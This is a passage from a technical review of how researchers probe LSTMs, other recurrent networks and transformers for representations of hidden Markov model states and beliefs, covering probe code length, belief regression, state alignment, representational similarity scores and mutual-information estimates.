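L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(y_{t_i+1} ... y_{t_{i+1}} | vectors)
```

where y stands for the labels and p_i for the probe trained on the first t_i of them. A probe that learns slowly pays for its poor early predictions, even if it is accurate by the end. The alternative *variational code* sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, so it charges directly for a complicated probe.

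On ELMo's word-embedding layer, which lies below the LSTMs, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the online code was also longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits), so the two measures disagree about which tags the layer encodes better. The variational method, which prunes unnecessary units, left the probe's two hidden layers with 214 and 137 units for the random tags, compared with 33 and 49 for the real ones.

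The measure also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's embedding layer with random ones. Accuracy on the first LSTM layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew by about half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

For HMM data, the advantage of measuring code length instead of accuracy could be considerable. In the A and B process, knowing three symbols instead of one raises the best accuracy on the true state by only two points, but it reduces the minimum code length by about a fifth, from 0.72 to 0.57 bits per label, excluding the bits needed to learn the probe. A probe achieves a shorter code if its predictions are nearly certain after 111 and close to even after 110, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure. Researchers should compare a probe's code length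 with the minimum as well as with the one bit per label of a uniform code.

### Information that the network doesn't use

Neither selectivity nor a short code shows that the network uses what a probe has found. Experiments contradict the common view, described in the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that a linear probe reveals features the network uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes on bidirectional LSTMs recovered properties that the networks' task didn't require, with accuracy well above chance even when those properties were distributed as random noise. Smaller networks retained less of this unnecessary information.

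In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a transformer, not an LSTM, on Mess3 data. Their probes predicted the belief state instead of choosing a label. An ordinary linear regression recovered the beliefs with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but shifting the transformer's vectors along the directions the probe had found barely changed the transformer's predictions.

The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. If one describes the vectors along uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight for a direction is

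```
w = cov / (var + λ/n)
```

Here cov is the direction's covariance with the target, var is the variance of the vectors along that direction, n is the number of vectors, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has λ = 0, so a direction along which the vectors hardly vary can receive a very large weight if those small variations correlate with the target. In the transformer, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ had 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

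With a suitable penalty, the probe's error rose to 0.004, but shifting the vectors along its directions changed the predictions almost as the new beliefs required. The more accurate probe was therefore misleading, and testing on new sequences didn't expose the problem because that probe was still about ten times more accurate there. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by how these shifts affected the network's predictions, which can't be judged from the probe's accuracy alone. Their theory covers regression probes but not classification probes, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on an LSTM.

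### Information that a linear probe misses

A probe can also fail when the information is in the hidden vector and the network relies on it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine tokens, chosen from 30, and then repeat them in order. Small GRUs used the same directions in the hidden vector for every position and marked the position by magnitude.

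A simplified version with two tokens, p and q, shows why this defeats a linear probe. Let p be the vector (1, 0) and q the vector (0, 1). The network adds the first token at full size and the second at 0.4 of its size:

| Sequence | Hidden vector | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| qq | (0, 1.4) | q |
| qp | (0.4, 1) | p |
| pq | (1, 0.4) | q |
| pp | (1.4, 0) | p |

The four vectors lie on a straight line, in the order shown. A single threshold in the middle of the line identifies the first token perfectly. The second token alternates along the line, so no single threshold can classify more than three of the four vectors correctly. The network can still recover both tokens by outputting the larger one, subtracting it, and decoding the other from the remainder.

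The trained GRUs with 64 units repeated 97% of sequences correctly, but a linear probe that had to identify all the tokens at once scored 1%, and a nonlinear one scored 4%. A probe that identified and removed one token at a time scored 97%. In GRUs with 1,024 units, the linear probe reached 99%. Csordás and colleagues also replaced single tokens in the 64-unit networks by adding suitably scaled vectors. This worked 87% of the time, so the networks use the vectors' magnitudes.

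They chose GRUs because an LSTM has two vectors to modify. They suspect that LSTMs can store sequences in the same way, but did not test this. This way of storing sequences suits a task in which the network recalls a list in order and receives each of its outputs as input. When they withheld those outputs, the linear probe's score for 64 units rose to 89%. Predicting HMM data doesn't require recalling a list, so there is less reason to expect an LSTM to learn this scheme there.

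A failed linear probe is weak evidence that the network doesn't encode the latent state. According to earlier work summarised in *Excess Separability* (2026), the failure shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point. In an LSTM, the probe might be reading the hidden vector h when the information is in the cell state c.

### Accurate probes and continuous beliefs

Suppose a network trained on Mess3 stores the exact belief state as three numbers. A linear probe can use these probabilities as its scores for the latent states. It will then always pick the most probable state and reach the accuracy ceiling for predicting the true state. The vectors still form a fractal in a triangle, but the probe only divides the triangle into three regions with straight lines.

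That division discards most of what the network stores. With Riechers and colleagues' settings, the belief in the second state is 0.59 after ab and 0.97 after bb. The probe gives both vectors the same label, although the probability that the next symbol is b is 0.50 after ab and 0.76 after bb.

One check for discreteness is to collect the vectors to which the probe gives the same label and compare the network's own predictions for them. If the predictions vary with the belief, the network makes finer distinctions than the labels show. Another check is to plot the difference between the probe's scores for two states. Discrete states should produce separate humps, while a graded belief can produce an unbroken spread across the boundary. The plotted vectors should be held out from the probe's training, because a probe with many weights can create a gap between the vectors it was trained on.

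## Recovering the belief over latent states from the hidden vector

A classification probe predicts only one latent state from each hidden vector. To test whether the network stores the probabilities of all the states, researchers use *belief regression*, which predicts the whole belief state from the hidden vector.

### Fitting the map

The regression looks for an *affine map*, which multiplies the vector by fixed weights and adds a constant. If a is the hidden vector, written as a row, and η is the belief a perfect observer would hold after the same symbols, the prediction is

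```
η̂ = aL + b
```

For a hidden vector of 256 numbers and three latent states, L and b contain 771 numbers in total, which stay the same for every sequence. An affine map can rotate, stretch and flatten the cloud of hidden vectors but can't bend it, so if the output is the Mess3 fractal, some projection of the vectors onto a plane already had that shape.

Such a simple map is worth trying because the probability of any future string is a linear function of the belief. A belief halfway between two others therefore gives predictions halfway between theirs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) infers from this that two contexts with nearby beliefs must lead to similar predictions. A network could still arrange its vectors differently, so experiments are needed to show whether the map exists.

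Riechers and colleagues fit it as follows:

1. Run the network on every sequence of up to eight symbols that the process can generate, and record the vector after the last symbol.
2. Calculate the belief after each sequence with the update rule.
3. Choose L and b to make the weighted squared error as small as possible:

```
MSE = Σ_n p_n ‖a_n L + b − η_n‖²
```

Here p_n is the probability of sequence n, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. Common sequences therefore count more than rare ones. The square root of this quantity is the *root mean square error* (RMSE), the typical distance between the predicted and true beliefs.

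Riechers and colleagues discard every direction along which the vectors' spread is below a fraction r of the largest spread, to avoid enormous weights on directions along which the vectors hardly vary. They choose r by tenfold cross-validation. For each candidate r, they fit the map on nine-tenths of the sequences, measure its error on the remaining tenth, and repeat this for each tenth. They keep the r with the lowest average error and fit the final map to all the sequences, so the errors they report are for sequences used in the fit.

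Other studies report R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the beliefs. A perfect map scores 1, and always guessing the average belief scores 0.

An affine map can reach a high R² from a plain record of the symbols, even though nothing has updated a belief. One example is predicting the beliefs of an observer who has seen three symbols from the A and B process. Always guessing even odds gives an RMSE of 0.50. An affine map that receives only the latest symbol reaches an R² of 0.71, and one that receives all three symbols as separate inputs reaches 0.98, with an RMSE of 0.065. A network's score on data like this should therefore be compared with the score from such a record.

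### The original test on transformers

Shai and colleagues introduced belief regression in 2024, using transformers trained to predict the next symbol. The transformers had four layers, represented each position with 64 numbers and read up to ten symbols. On Mess3 data, a projection of the final layer's activations onto a plane closely resembled the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

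They checked the result in several ways. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved. When they fitted the map on a random 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the error was similar. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as a target but removed its connection to the sequences. The regression then mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

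That collapse shows that regression can't produce a fractal from just any high-dimensional data. There are 88,572 Mess3 sequences of up to ten symbols, far too many for a map from 64 numbers to fit arbitrary targets. But even a plain record of recent symbols would pass this control, because shuffling destroys every relation between the beliefs and the input.

Since Mess3's next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, the transformer might represent only its next prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, Random-Random-XOR, which repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. The process has five latent states and 36 possible beliefs. An observer who knows that the first random bit is next gives even odds on the next symbol, as does one who knows that the second is next, but they hold different beliefs.

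The activations of all the transformer's layers, joined together, represented these beliefs well, but no single layer did. Shai and colleagues then measured the distance between each pair of recovered beliefs. These distances matched those between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but those between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. For Mess3, both kinds of distance matched well, as the theory predicts.

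The comparison somewhat favours the beliefs, because the regression had fitted the map to them. The regression also had ample freedom to place each belief where the theory predicted, since there were only 36 beliefs and the joined vector had at least 256 numbers. Even so, the fit could succeed only if the transformer distinguished histories that it didn't need to distinguish for its next prediction. A plain record of the symbols wouldn't have been enough, since no weighted sum of two bits reveals whether they differ.

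Shai and colleagues suggest that the final layer can lose such distinctions because the output needs only the next-symbol probabilities. The top layer of a stacked LSTM could lose them for the same reason, which is a good reason to examine all the layers together.

### The LSTM experiments

Shai and colleagues cite a 2024 hackathon project by Keenan Pepper that found the same belief geometries in recurrent networks. Riechers and colleagues ran the fullest test on LSTMs. They trained an LSTM, a GRU, a simple recurrent network and a transformer on each of four processes, for a total of 16 networks.

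The joined vector has 256 numbers, 64 from each of an LSTM's four layers, so it can include only one of each layer's two vectors. This is presumably the output vector h, which standard software returns at every step. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what the cell vectors hold. Riechers and colleagues used no dropout or other regularisation, so any pressure towards compact representations came from the prediction task and the training algorithm.

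The LSTM trained on Mess3 reproduced both the triangle and the fractal inside it. Regression errors were clearly lower for trained LSTMs than for LSTMs with random weights, though the paper shows them only as bars, without values. The GRUs and simple recurrent networks gave similar results.

Riechers and colleagues tracked the error during training on one of the other processes, the Bloch Walk. The error fell along with the prediction loss, dropping by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 of 20,000 epochs. Later layers gave lower errors than early ones, and the joined vector gave the most accurate fit.

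An 80% fall in RMSE cuts the unexplained variance by 96%. That could mean a rise in R² from 0 to 0.96, but also from 0.75 to 0.99. The relative figure therefore shows that training made the map much more accurate, but not how accurate it already was with an untrained LSTM. The second case is plausible because random recurrent networks can retain recent symbols.

They also compared the angles between belief vectors using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Across Mess3, the Bloch Walk and a third process, the similarities between recovered beliefs matched those between true beliefs with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00, for both LSTMs and transformers. This confirms that the fit preserves the whole arrangement of beliefs, but it isn't independent evidence, because the similarities are computed from the map's output and any map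 that places every belief accurately will also get the angles right.

### Processes with no finite set of latent states

Three of the four processes cannot be generated by a finite HMM. They come from *generalised* HMMs, which keep the belief update rule but allow negative numbers in the matrices T^(x), as long as no string gets a negative probability. The vector η still determines all predictions, but its entries need not be probabilities.

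Simplex, the research organisation of Shai and Riechers, explains that an HMM's latent states are mutually exclusive, so certainty about state A rules out state B, whereas in a generalised model two states of complete certainty can overlap.

A single quantum bit can generate the Bloch Walk, which has four symbols, 0 to 3. Only the generating model is quantum; the data and the LSTM are classical. The belief is a point in a disc of radius 1, with coordinates b_x and b_z. At the settings Riechers and colleagues used, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.25 + 0.069b_z and 1 with probability 0.25 − 0.069b_z. The probabilities of 2 and 3 depend on b_x in the same way.

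Reading a 0 raises b_z and reverses the sign of b_x. Reading a 2 raises b_x and reverses the sign of b_z:

| Symbols read | b_x | b_z | Probability of 0 next | Probability of 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| 02 | 0.27 | −0.26 | 0.232 | 0.268 |
| 022 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.266 | 0.234 |

An early 0 can thus raise or lower the probability of another 0, depending on whether an even or odd number of 2s and 3s has followed. An affine map from a plain record of the symbols can't express this, so here the LSTM has to combine symbols rather than just store them. It learned the geometry even though doing so improves prediction very little. Even an observer who knew the latent state with certainty would reduce the uncertainty about the next symbol by only about 0.03 bits from the 2 bits of a uniform guess.

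The Moon process, with symbols a, b and c, has neither a finite HMM nor a finite quantum model. Its matrices amount to a running total that rises by 1 with each b, falls by about 0.69 with each c, and resets to zero with each a. An a never immediately follows another a. After the first a, the total determines the belief, which moves along a curve. No combination of b's and c's returns the total to exactly zero, so the number of possible beliefs is infinite.

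The last process, FRDN, has two symbols, a and b. The probability that exactly k b's separate two successive a's is 0.49^k × sin²(1000k), for k of at least 1 and with the angle in radians. A perfect predictor has to count the b's since the last a. Each further b moves the belief about 112 degrees around a closed curve, never returning to exactly the same point.

LSTMs trained on these processes matched compact models that have no discrete latent states, in the same test that found the Mess3 triangle. The triangle is therefore weak evidence that an LSTM represents three distinct states. The regression finds a vector that determines the predictions, and its coordinates mean "probability of state 1", "probability of state 2" and so on because the researcher chose those probabilities as the target. No finite HMM generates the Bloch Walk data, so no analysis of that data could match clusters to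 the true latent states of one.

Riechers and colleagues also asked whether the networks might represent a finite approximation instead. They built *third-order Markov models*, which predict from the last three symbols. For the Bloch Walk this gives 4³ = 64 states, the same as the number of units in one layer. The networks fitted these models poorly. The R² for cosine similarity was 0.42 to 0.56 on the Bloch Walk, 0.36 on the Moon process, and 0.50 to 0.88 on Mess3.

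This rules out a network with a separate direction for every combination of three symbols, but not one that records each recent symbol separately. For the Bloch Walk, recording the last three symbols separately takes only 12 numbers, and no affine map can turn those into 64 mutually perpendicular states, so such a record would also fail the comparison.

### How strict a test the four processes provide

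Each process leaves a gap that another one only partly fills. The counts below follow from the matrices that Riechers and colleagues give:

| Process | Possible sequences of up to 8 symbols | Distinct beliefs they produce | Do next-symbol probabilities fix the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 9,840 | thousands | yes |
| Bloch Walk | 87,380 | thousands | yes |
| Moon | 5,273 | at most 80 | yes |
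| FRDN | 510 | at most 16 | no |

When next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, much of the result can follow from good prediction alone. The LSTM's output layer applies the softmax function to scores that are weighted sums of the top layer's h. If the LSTM predicts perfectly, the score for 0 minus the score for 1 equals the logarithm of the ratio of their true probabilities. On the Bloch Walk, that logarithm is within 3% of proportional to b_z, and the corresponding logarithm for 2 and 3 is within 3% of proportional to b_x. An affine map could therefore recover the belief almost perfectly from the top layer of any LSTM that predicted the Bloch Walk perfectly.

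The argument is weaker for Mess3. Its next-symbol probabilities range from 0.11 to 0.77, and the logarithm is noticeably nonlinear over that range. An accurate fit there therefore gives more evidence about how the LSTM arranges its vectors.

FRDN avoids the problem, since the single probability of an a can't determine a belief with three free coordinates. But it has at most 16 beliefs in eight symbols. If an LSTM kept one vector for each, an affine map from 256 numbers could send those 16 vectors to any targets, unless the vectors happened to span fewer than 15 dimensions. A good fit shows that the LSTM keeps the count of b's, including distinctions it needs only later, but gives little evidence about whether it places its vectors around a closed curve. A stricter test would use a process with thousands of beliefs that next-symbol probabilities don't determine.

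The short sequences limit the result too. There are only 6,561 Mess3 sequences of eight symbols, and training drew 512 million, so the LSTM was trained on each one about 78,000 times on average. It could have learned a response to each sequence separately. An LSTM can process sequences longer than those in its training, so researchers could fit the map on sequences of eight symbols and test it on sequences of eighty. Such a test would use data unlike the training data, where Simplex expects the architecture to matter more.

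All 16 networks also used the same random seed, and the paper lists one trained network for each combination of architecture and process. Similar results from four architectures make luck a less likely explanation, but they don't show how much an LSTM's results vary from run to run.

Another problem is that the regression, which finds the best match to the theory across 256 dimensions, may use directions that barely affect the LSTM's output, as in the transformer that Emneby and colleagues studied. Cross-validation might not reveal this, since Riechers and colleagues choose r by how accurately the map predicts beliefs. Some of the thresholds they tried would keep directions with less than a trillionth of the largest variance.

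Recent work has concentrated on transformers, so it hasn't settled these questions for LSTMs. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), for example, extends the original experiment to transformers of different sizes, with the same Mess3 settings and sequences of ten symbols.

### Controls from language models

Research on pre-trained language models offers controls that would also work for LSTMs. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave such models long sequences from HMMs they had not been trained on. The models had to infer the pattern from the sequence itself, and their predictions usually approached the optimum as the sequence grew longer.

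Dai and colleagues looked for beliefs in a model with 1.7 billion parameters by reducing its activations to the directions of greatest variance, then fitting a regression with a penalty on large weights. They used 80% of the sequences for fitting and the other 20% for testing. For an HMM with three states, 243 directions were enough to recover the beliefs almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards, although the triangle formed by the recovered beliefs was still visibly noisy.

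Their shuffling control is stricter than a visual check. They shuffle the beliefs among the training vectors, fit the map again with the same settings, and score it on test vectors with their correct beliefs. A map that fits the training data only because it is flexible will not help predict the test beliefs. This control would be especially useful for FRDN. With 510 sequences and 256 independent activations, an unweighted, unregularised regression would reach an R² of about 0.5 on shuffled targets if it were scored on the data used to fit it.

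Dai and colleagues also found that R² behaved differently on sequences of only four symbols, because the beliefs were less varied. A mean squared error of 0.001, for example, gives an R² of 0.99 if the beliefs have a variance of 0.1, but only 0.5 if the variance is 0.002. RMSE, by contrast, can be small just because the beliefs lie close together. After one Bloch Walk symbol, every belief is 0.27 from the centre, so always guessing the centre gives an RMSE of 0.27. Studies of short sequences should report both measures separately for each sequence length.

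Recovering the beliefs by regression didn't show that the model used them at that layer. Dai and colleagues tested this by replacing activations from one sequence with activations from another and checking whether the prediction changed to match. For an HMM that switched states slowly and had noisy symbols, the beliefs were already recoverable in layers 0 to 2, but replacing the full activation vector there did not make the prediction match. In later layers, even the smallest change that altered the recovered belief was enough. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the beliefs were recoverable, but replacing the full vector failed at every layer.

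An LSTM can't bypass a changed vector by attending to earlier positions, as a transformer can, because it carries all its information about earlier inputs in h and c. If a researcher replaces both in every layer with their values from another sequence, the LSTM must then predict as it would after that sequence. Replacing only the part that a regression identifies might still leave the predictions unchanged.

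In the same study, Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a single HMM with three states and three symbols. Its activations held a record of recent symbols, and its output weights closely matched the best linear predictor from such a record. The match stopped improving at a window of about six symbols. In the pre-trained models too, representations based on a short window of symbols influenced predictions more than those based on the other candidate algorithms they compared. A network may therefore yield an accurate belief regression without ever updating a belief, by approximating the result from a window of recent symbols.

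One way to isolate what a network has learned about the transitions is to compare it with a network that hasn't learned them. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) does this for a language model trained on text with eight planted latent states. A control model had seen the eight states just as often but hadn't learned how each state constrains the next. It could still infer the current state after enough text, and its R² was only about 0.08 lower. Most of the score therefore came from recognizing the states from the text, and about 0.08 came from having learned their order. The equivalent control for an LSTM would be a second network trained on data with the same emission probabilities but different transitions.

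### Beliefs in networks trained to predict reward

Recurrent networks can also learn to represent beliefs when trained on tasks other than next-symbol prediction. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023), Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate *value*, the total future reward an animal can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The networks received only observations such as cues and rewards, not the hidden state of the task.

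Training used the *reward prediction error*. If V_t is the estimate at step t, r_{t+1} the next reward and γ a number below 1 that discounts the future, the error is

```
δ_t = r_{t+1} + γV_{t+1} − V_t
```

The network adjusts its weights to reduce these errors. The rule does not include latent states, but their probabilities help to predict reward. Like the probability of a future string, value is a linear function of the belief, and for the same reason.

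Hennig and colleagues found that the trained networks' hidden vectors encoded information about beliefs, but only when the networks were large enough. The networks also reproduced reward prediction errors like those recorded in animals. This supports the idea that beliefs emerge because they are useful for prediction generally, though a network that predicts value needs less detail about them. If two beliefs lead to the same expected rewards after every possible continuation, the network can represent them identically, even when they imply different observations.

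## Aligning states and scoring whole representations

A clustering algorithm numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 1 need not correspond to latent state 1. In *state alignment*, researchers pair each latent state with the cluster that best matches it, then check whether the clusters have the same transitions and symbol predictions as the states. If the hidden vectors don't form clusters, researchers can instead compare the whole set of vectors with the latent states or beliefs.

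### Matching clusters to latent states

An HMM's latent states can be renamed without changing the data, so *Evaluation of Spectral Learning for the Identification of Hidden Markov Models* (2015) reorders an estimated HMM's transition and emission tables to match the true ones before measuring the error. Any belief computed from the estimated HMM needs its entries reordered in the same way, and *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026) does this with an explicit alignment step.

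If the network and the HMM have processed the same sequence, the researcher can count how often each cluster coincides with each state. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) turns these counts into costs:

```
C_ij = −(number of steps in cluster i and state j)
```

The best one-to-one matching has the lowest total cost. Twelve clusters can be matched to twelve states in 479 million ways, but the *Hungarian algorithm* finds the best matching without trying them all. It adds constants to or subtracts them from entire rows and columns, which changes every matching's total by the same amount and so leaves the best matching the same. It stops when no cost is negative and some matching uses only zeros, because no other matching can then have a lower total.

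Take 1,000 steps of the A and B process and a network whose two clusters depend only on the latest symbol. The expected counts are:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 (after a 0) | 100 | 400 |
| Cluster 2 (after a 1) | 400 | 100 |

Matching cluster 2 with A and cluster 1 with B accounts for 800 steps, while the opposite matching accounts for 200. The agreement of 80% is close to the ceiling of 83%, so the alignment looks successful.

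The transition tables, however, differ. After a 1, the next symbol is another 1 with probability 0.64, so the network stays in cluster 2 with that probability and leaves with probability 0.36. The HMM stays in state A with probability 0.90 and leaves with probability 0.10. *EMHMM Simulation Study* (2018) measures such differences by adding their absolute values, which gives 0.51 for this row.

A network that used the last three symbols to choose the more likely state would do much better on this test:

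| | Latest symbol | Last three symbols | HMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the true state | 80% | 82% | |
| Probability of staying in A | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Probability of a 1 next, from A | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The extra memory adds only two points of agreement but closes most of the gap in the transition table. It hardly changes the emission table because each cluster still mixes steps from both latent states, so an exact match is the wrong target for this process. But for a unifilar HMM, both tables should match once the observer has identified the state.

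States can't be matched by counting shared steps when the two models come from different data. *Understanding Long-Term Dynamics of Individual Metro Usage* (2026) instead matches states by their average emissions, how long they last and their outgoing transition probabilities, and compares the result with randomly permuted labels. *EMHMM Simulation Study* orders the states to make the transition tables and starting probabilities as similar as possible, so some of the similarity between the tables comes from the matching itself. Matching by shared steps doesn't use the transition tables, so comparing them remains a separate test.

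A table of output probabilities can also match when the states don't. Torre and colleagues found that their simple recurrent networks closely matched the target HMMs in the probabilities of successive output symbols, although the networks' slow regions didn't correspond one for one to the latent states. For longer chains of states, the networks reproduced the finer gradations in output by changing how the output weights lined up with the orbit of activity.

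### When one state has several clusters

One-to-one matching gives misleadingly low agreement when a network splits a state into several clusters. For example, a DFA that tracks whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s has two states. If a network has a separate cluster for each combination of state and latest symbol, each of its four clusters contains a quarter of the steps on random bits. The Hungarian algorithm can match only two of the clusters to DFA states, so agreement is 50%, even though every cluster is pure and the ambiguity is zero.

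*Many-to-one matching* gives each cluster the label of its most common state, which raises agreement to 100%. Merging clusters with the same label also makes the transitions correct, so that a 1 always changes the state and a 0 never does. When the models have unequal numbers of states, *EMHMM Simulation Study* instead duplicates a state in the smaller model, choosing the one that leaves the smallest difference between the tables.

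Many-to-one matching can also give high scores to clusters that are unrelated to the states. Suppose 200 vectors each come from one of two states with equal probability and are grouped at random. The expected agreement is 54% with two clusters of 100, 62% with twenty clusters of 10, 75% with a hundred clusters of 2, and 100% if every vector has its own cluster. Researchers can remove this advantage by choosing each cluster's label on some sequences and measuring agreement on others, where random clusters would score about 50%.

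Merging can also hide differences in belief, such as 0.95 and 0.56 in A, so clusters should share a label only if their transitions and emissions are also similar.

### Scores that need no clusters

Several scores compare two tables of numbers directly. Each row of X holds the hidden vector at one step, and the matching row of Y holds the reference for that step, such as the belief. Both tables have their column averages subtracted.

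*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of rows in X, does the same in Y, and correlates the two lists. A thousand steps give 499,500 distances. The comparison of pairwise distances in belief regression is similar, but it uses beliefs recovered by a fitted map instead of the raw hidden vectors.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds the direction in X and the direction in Y that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is usually an average of the correlations. When the HMM has two latent states, the belief is effectively a single number, and the squared correlation equals the R² of belief regression.

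*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) adds up the squared covariances between all columns of X and all columns of Y, then adjusts for the spread within each table. Its linear version is

```
CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)
```

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

*Procrustes distance* rotates or reflects one table to lie as close as possible to the other and measures the remaining gap:

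```
d(X, Y) = min over rotations and reflections C of ‖X − YC‖
```

If the tables have different widths, one adds columns of zeros to the narrower one.

The changes that leave a score the same determine what it can't detect:

| Score | Changes to the vectors that leave it the same | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (ordinary distances) | Shifting, rotating, reflecting, scaling everything equally | Which units or directions hold the information |
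| CCA | Any invertible linear map, including unequal stretching | Whether a matching direction is large or negligible |
| Linear CKA | Shifting, rotating, reflecting, scaling everything equally | Which directions hold the information; it also gives small directions little weight |
| Procrustes | Shifting, rotating and reflecting; also equal scaling if both tables are first scaled to the same size | Which directions hold the information |

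Suppose a hidden vector has two uncorrelated entries: one with variance 100 that is unrelated to the belief, and one with variance 1 that equals the belief. CCA gives a perfect score of 1, while CKA gives 0.01. Both scores are correct, because the belief is easy to recover but accounts for very little of the vectors' variance. The network's weights could amplify the small entry, or they could leave it unused, as in the transformer that Emneby and colleagues studied.

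Like a linear probe, CCA can give a perfect score by chance when there are few distinct vectors. SVCCA, a common variant, reduces this risk by discarding the directions of least variance before applying CCA.

None of these scores depends on the network's output layer. Rotating every hidden vector without changing the output weights would generally make the predictions wrong but leave all four scores the same. The scores also don't depend on time order, since reordering the rows of X and Y in the same way leaves every score unchanged.

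### Choosing latent states or beliefs as the reference

The same network can get a poor or perfect score depending on what Y contains. Latent states are usually encoded in Y as *one-hot* vectors, with a 1 in the current state's position and zeros elsewhere. The table below gives the linear CKA for three imaginary networks that have read three symbols from the A and B process. Each network's hidden vector holds one number.

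| Reference | Network stores the belief | Network stores the more likely state | Network stores the latest symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| True latent state | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| More likely latent state | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Belief | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The belief-storing network's score of 0.50 against the true states is the highest that any number computed from three symbols can reach, because the symbols don't determine the state. A researcher might wrongly conclude from this score that the network had learned the HMM only partly. The score in the third row could instead make a network look better than it is, since a network with no memory beyond the latest symbol scores 0.71 against the beliefs.

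The table also shows how to distinguish a stored label from stored probabilities. A network that stores only the more likely state should score higher against those labels than against the beliefs, and a network that stores the belief should do the reverse. For Zero-One-Random, this comparison cannot separate the two from the third symbol on, because the observer is then always certain and the three references are identical.

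### Mutual information between hidden vectors and beliefs

Mutual information requires fewer assumptions than any of these scores, because the relationship between vectors and beliefs need not be linear or preserve distances. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured it while recurrent networks learned by reinforcement to estimate the future reward of each action from past observations and actions. The networks never received the beliefs.

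The experiments compared LSTMs, GRUs, MGUs and two *bistable* designs (BRC and nBRC) built for long memory. Each network had two recurrent layers of size 32, and each result comes from four training runs. In the T-Maze, an agent sees at the start whether the treasure lies up or down, then must remember this while it walks a corridor of 50 or 100 steps. In a stochastic version, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. In the Mountain Hike, the agent must reach a summit using only noisy readings of altitude. In the Varying Mountain Hike, it also doesn't know which way it is facing.

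To estimate the mutual information, they trained another neural network, T, to give high scores to true pairs of hidden vector h and belief b and low scores to shuffled pairs. This method, the *mutual information neural estimator* (MINE), uses the bound

```
I(h; b) ≥ mean of T(h, b) over true pairs − log(mean of exp T(h, b) over shuffled pairs)
```

T had two hidden layers of 256 units and was trained on 10,000 pairs. The exact belief is intractable for the Mountain Hikes, so T received a set of positions sampled from the belief.

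In the 50-step maze, the best agents reached about 6.5 bits. The maximum was 6.67 bits, the information needed to identify one of 102 equally common states. No network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. In the 100-step maze, the best agents reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits. Information and reward rose together during training:

| Environment | Correlation, all designs | Correlation, LSTMs |
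|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Stochastic T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The LSTMs encoded less information about the beliefs and earned lower rewards than most of the other designs in both the mazes and the Varying Mountain Hike. This suggests that LSTMs don't automatically learn to encode beliefs, though all the designs used the same training settings, and other settings might have suited LSTMs better.

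The stochastic maze is the relevant test of whether a network stores probabilities, because in the ordinary T-Maze the agent always has enough information to be certain of its state. The best agents in the stochastic maze had at least 4.5 bits of information, but the LSTMs' correlation between information and reward was also weakest there.

Mutual information can also rise during training simply because the agent explores more. Each measurement used sequences that the current agent produced, and an agent that gets stuck near the start visits few states, so its vectors have little information to hold. Lambrechts and colleagues addressed this by measuring mutual information on sequences from agents that acted partly or completely at random. It still rose during training, but they ran this check only on GRUs.

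They also added variables that had no effect on reward. Information about these variables generally fell during training, as expected if networks keep only what helps predict reward. But with four such variables in the T-Maze, a GRU's vectors still held more bits about the irrelevant variables than about the relevant ones, because the irrelevant ones were much less predictable. The number of bits alone therefore doesn't show which beliefs the network relies on.

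Mutual information doesn't change under invertible transformations of the vectors, so it can't show whether the belief is in a usable form. An untrained network that gave every past a different vector would, in principle, get the maximum score. In practice, MINE captures only what T can learn from a limited sample, so its estimates depend partly on how accessible the information is.

### Testing whether two machines can simulate each other

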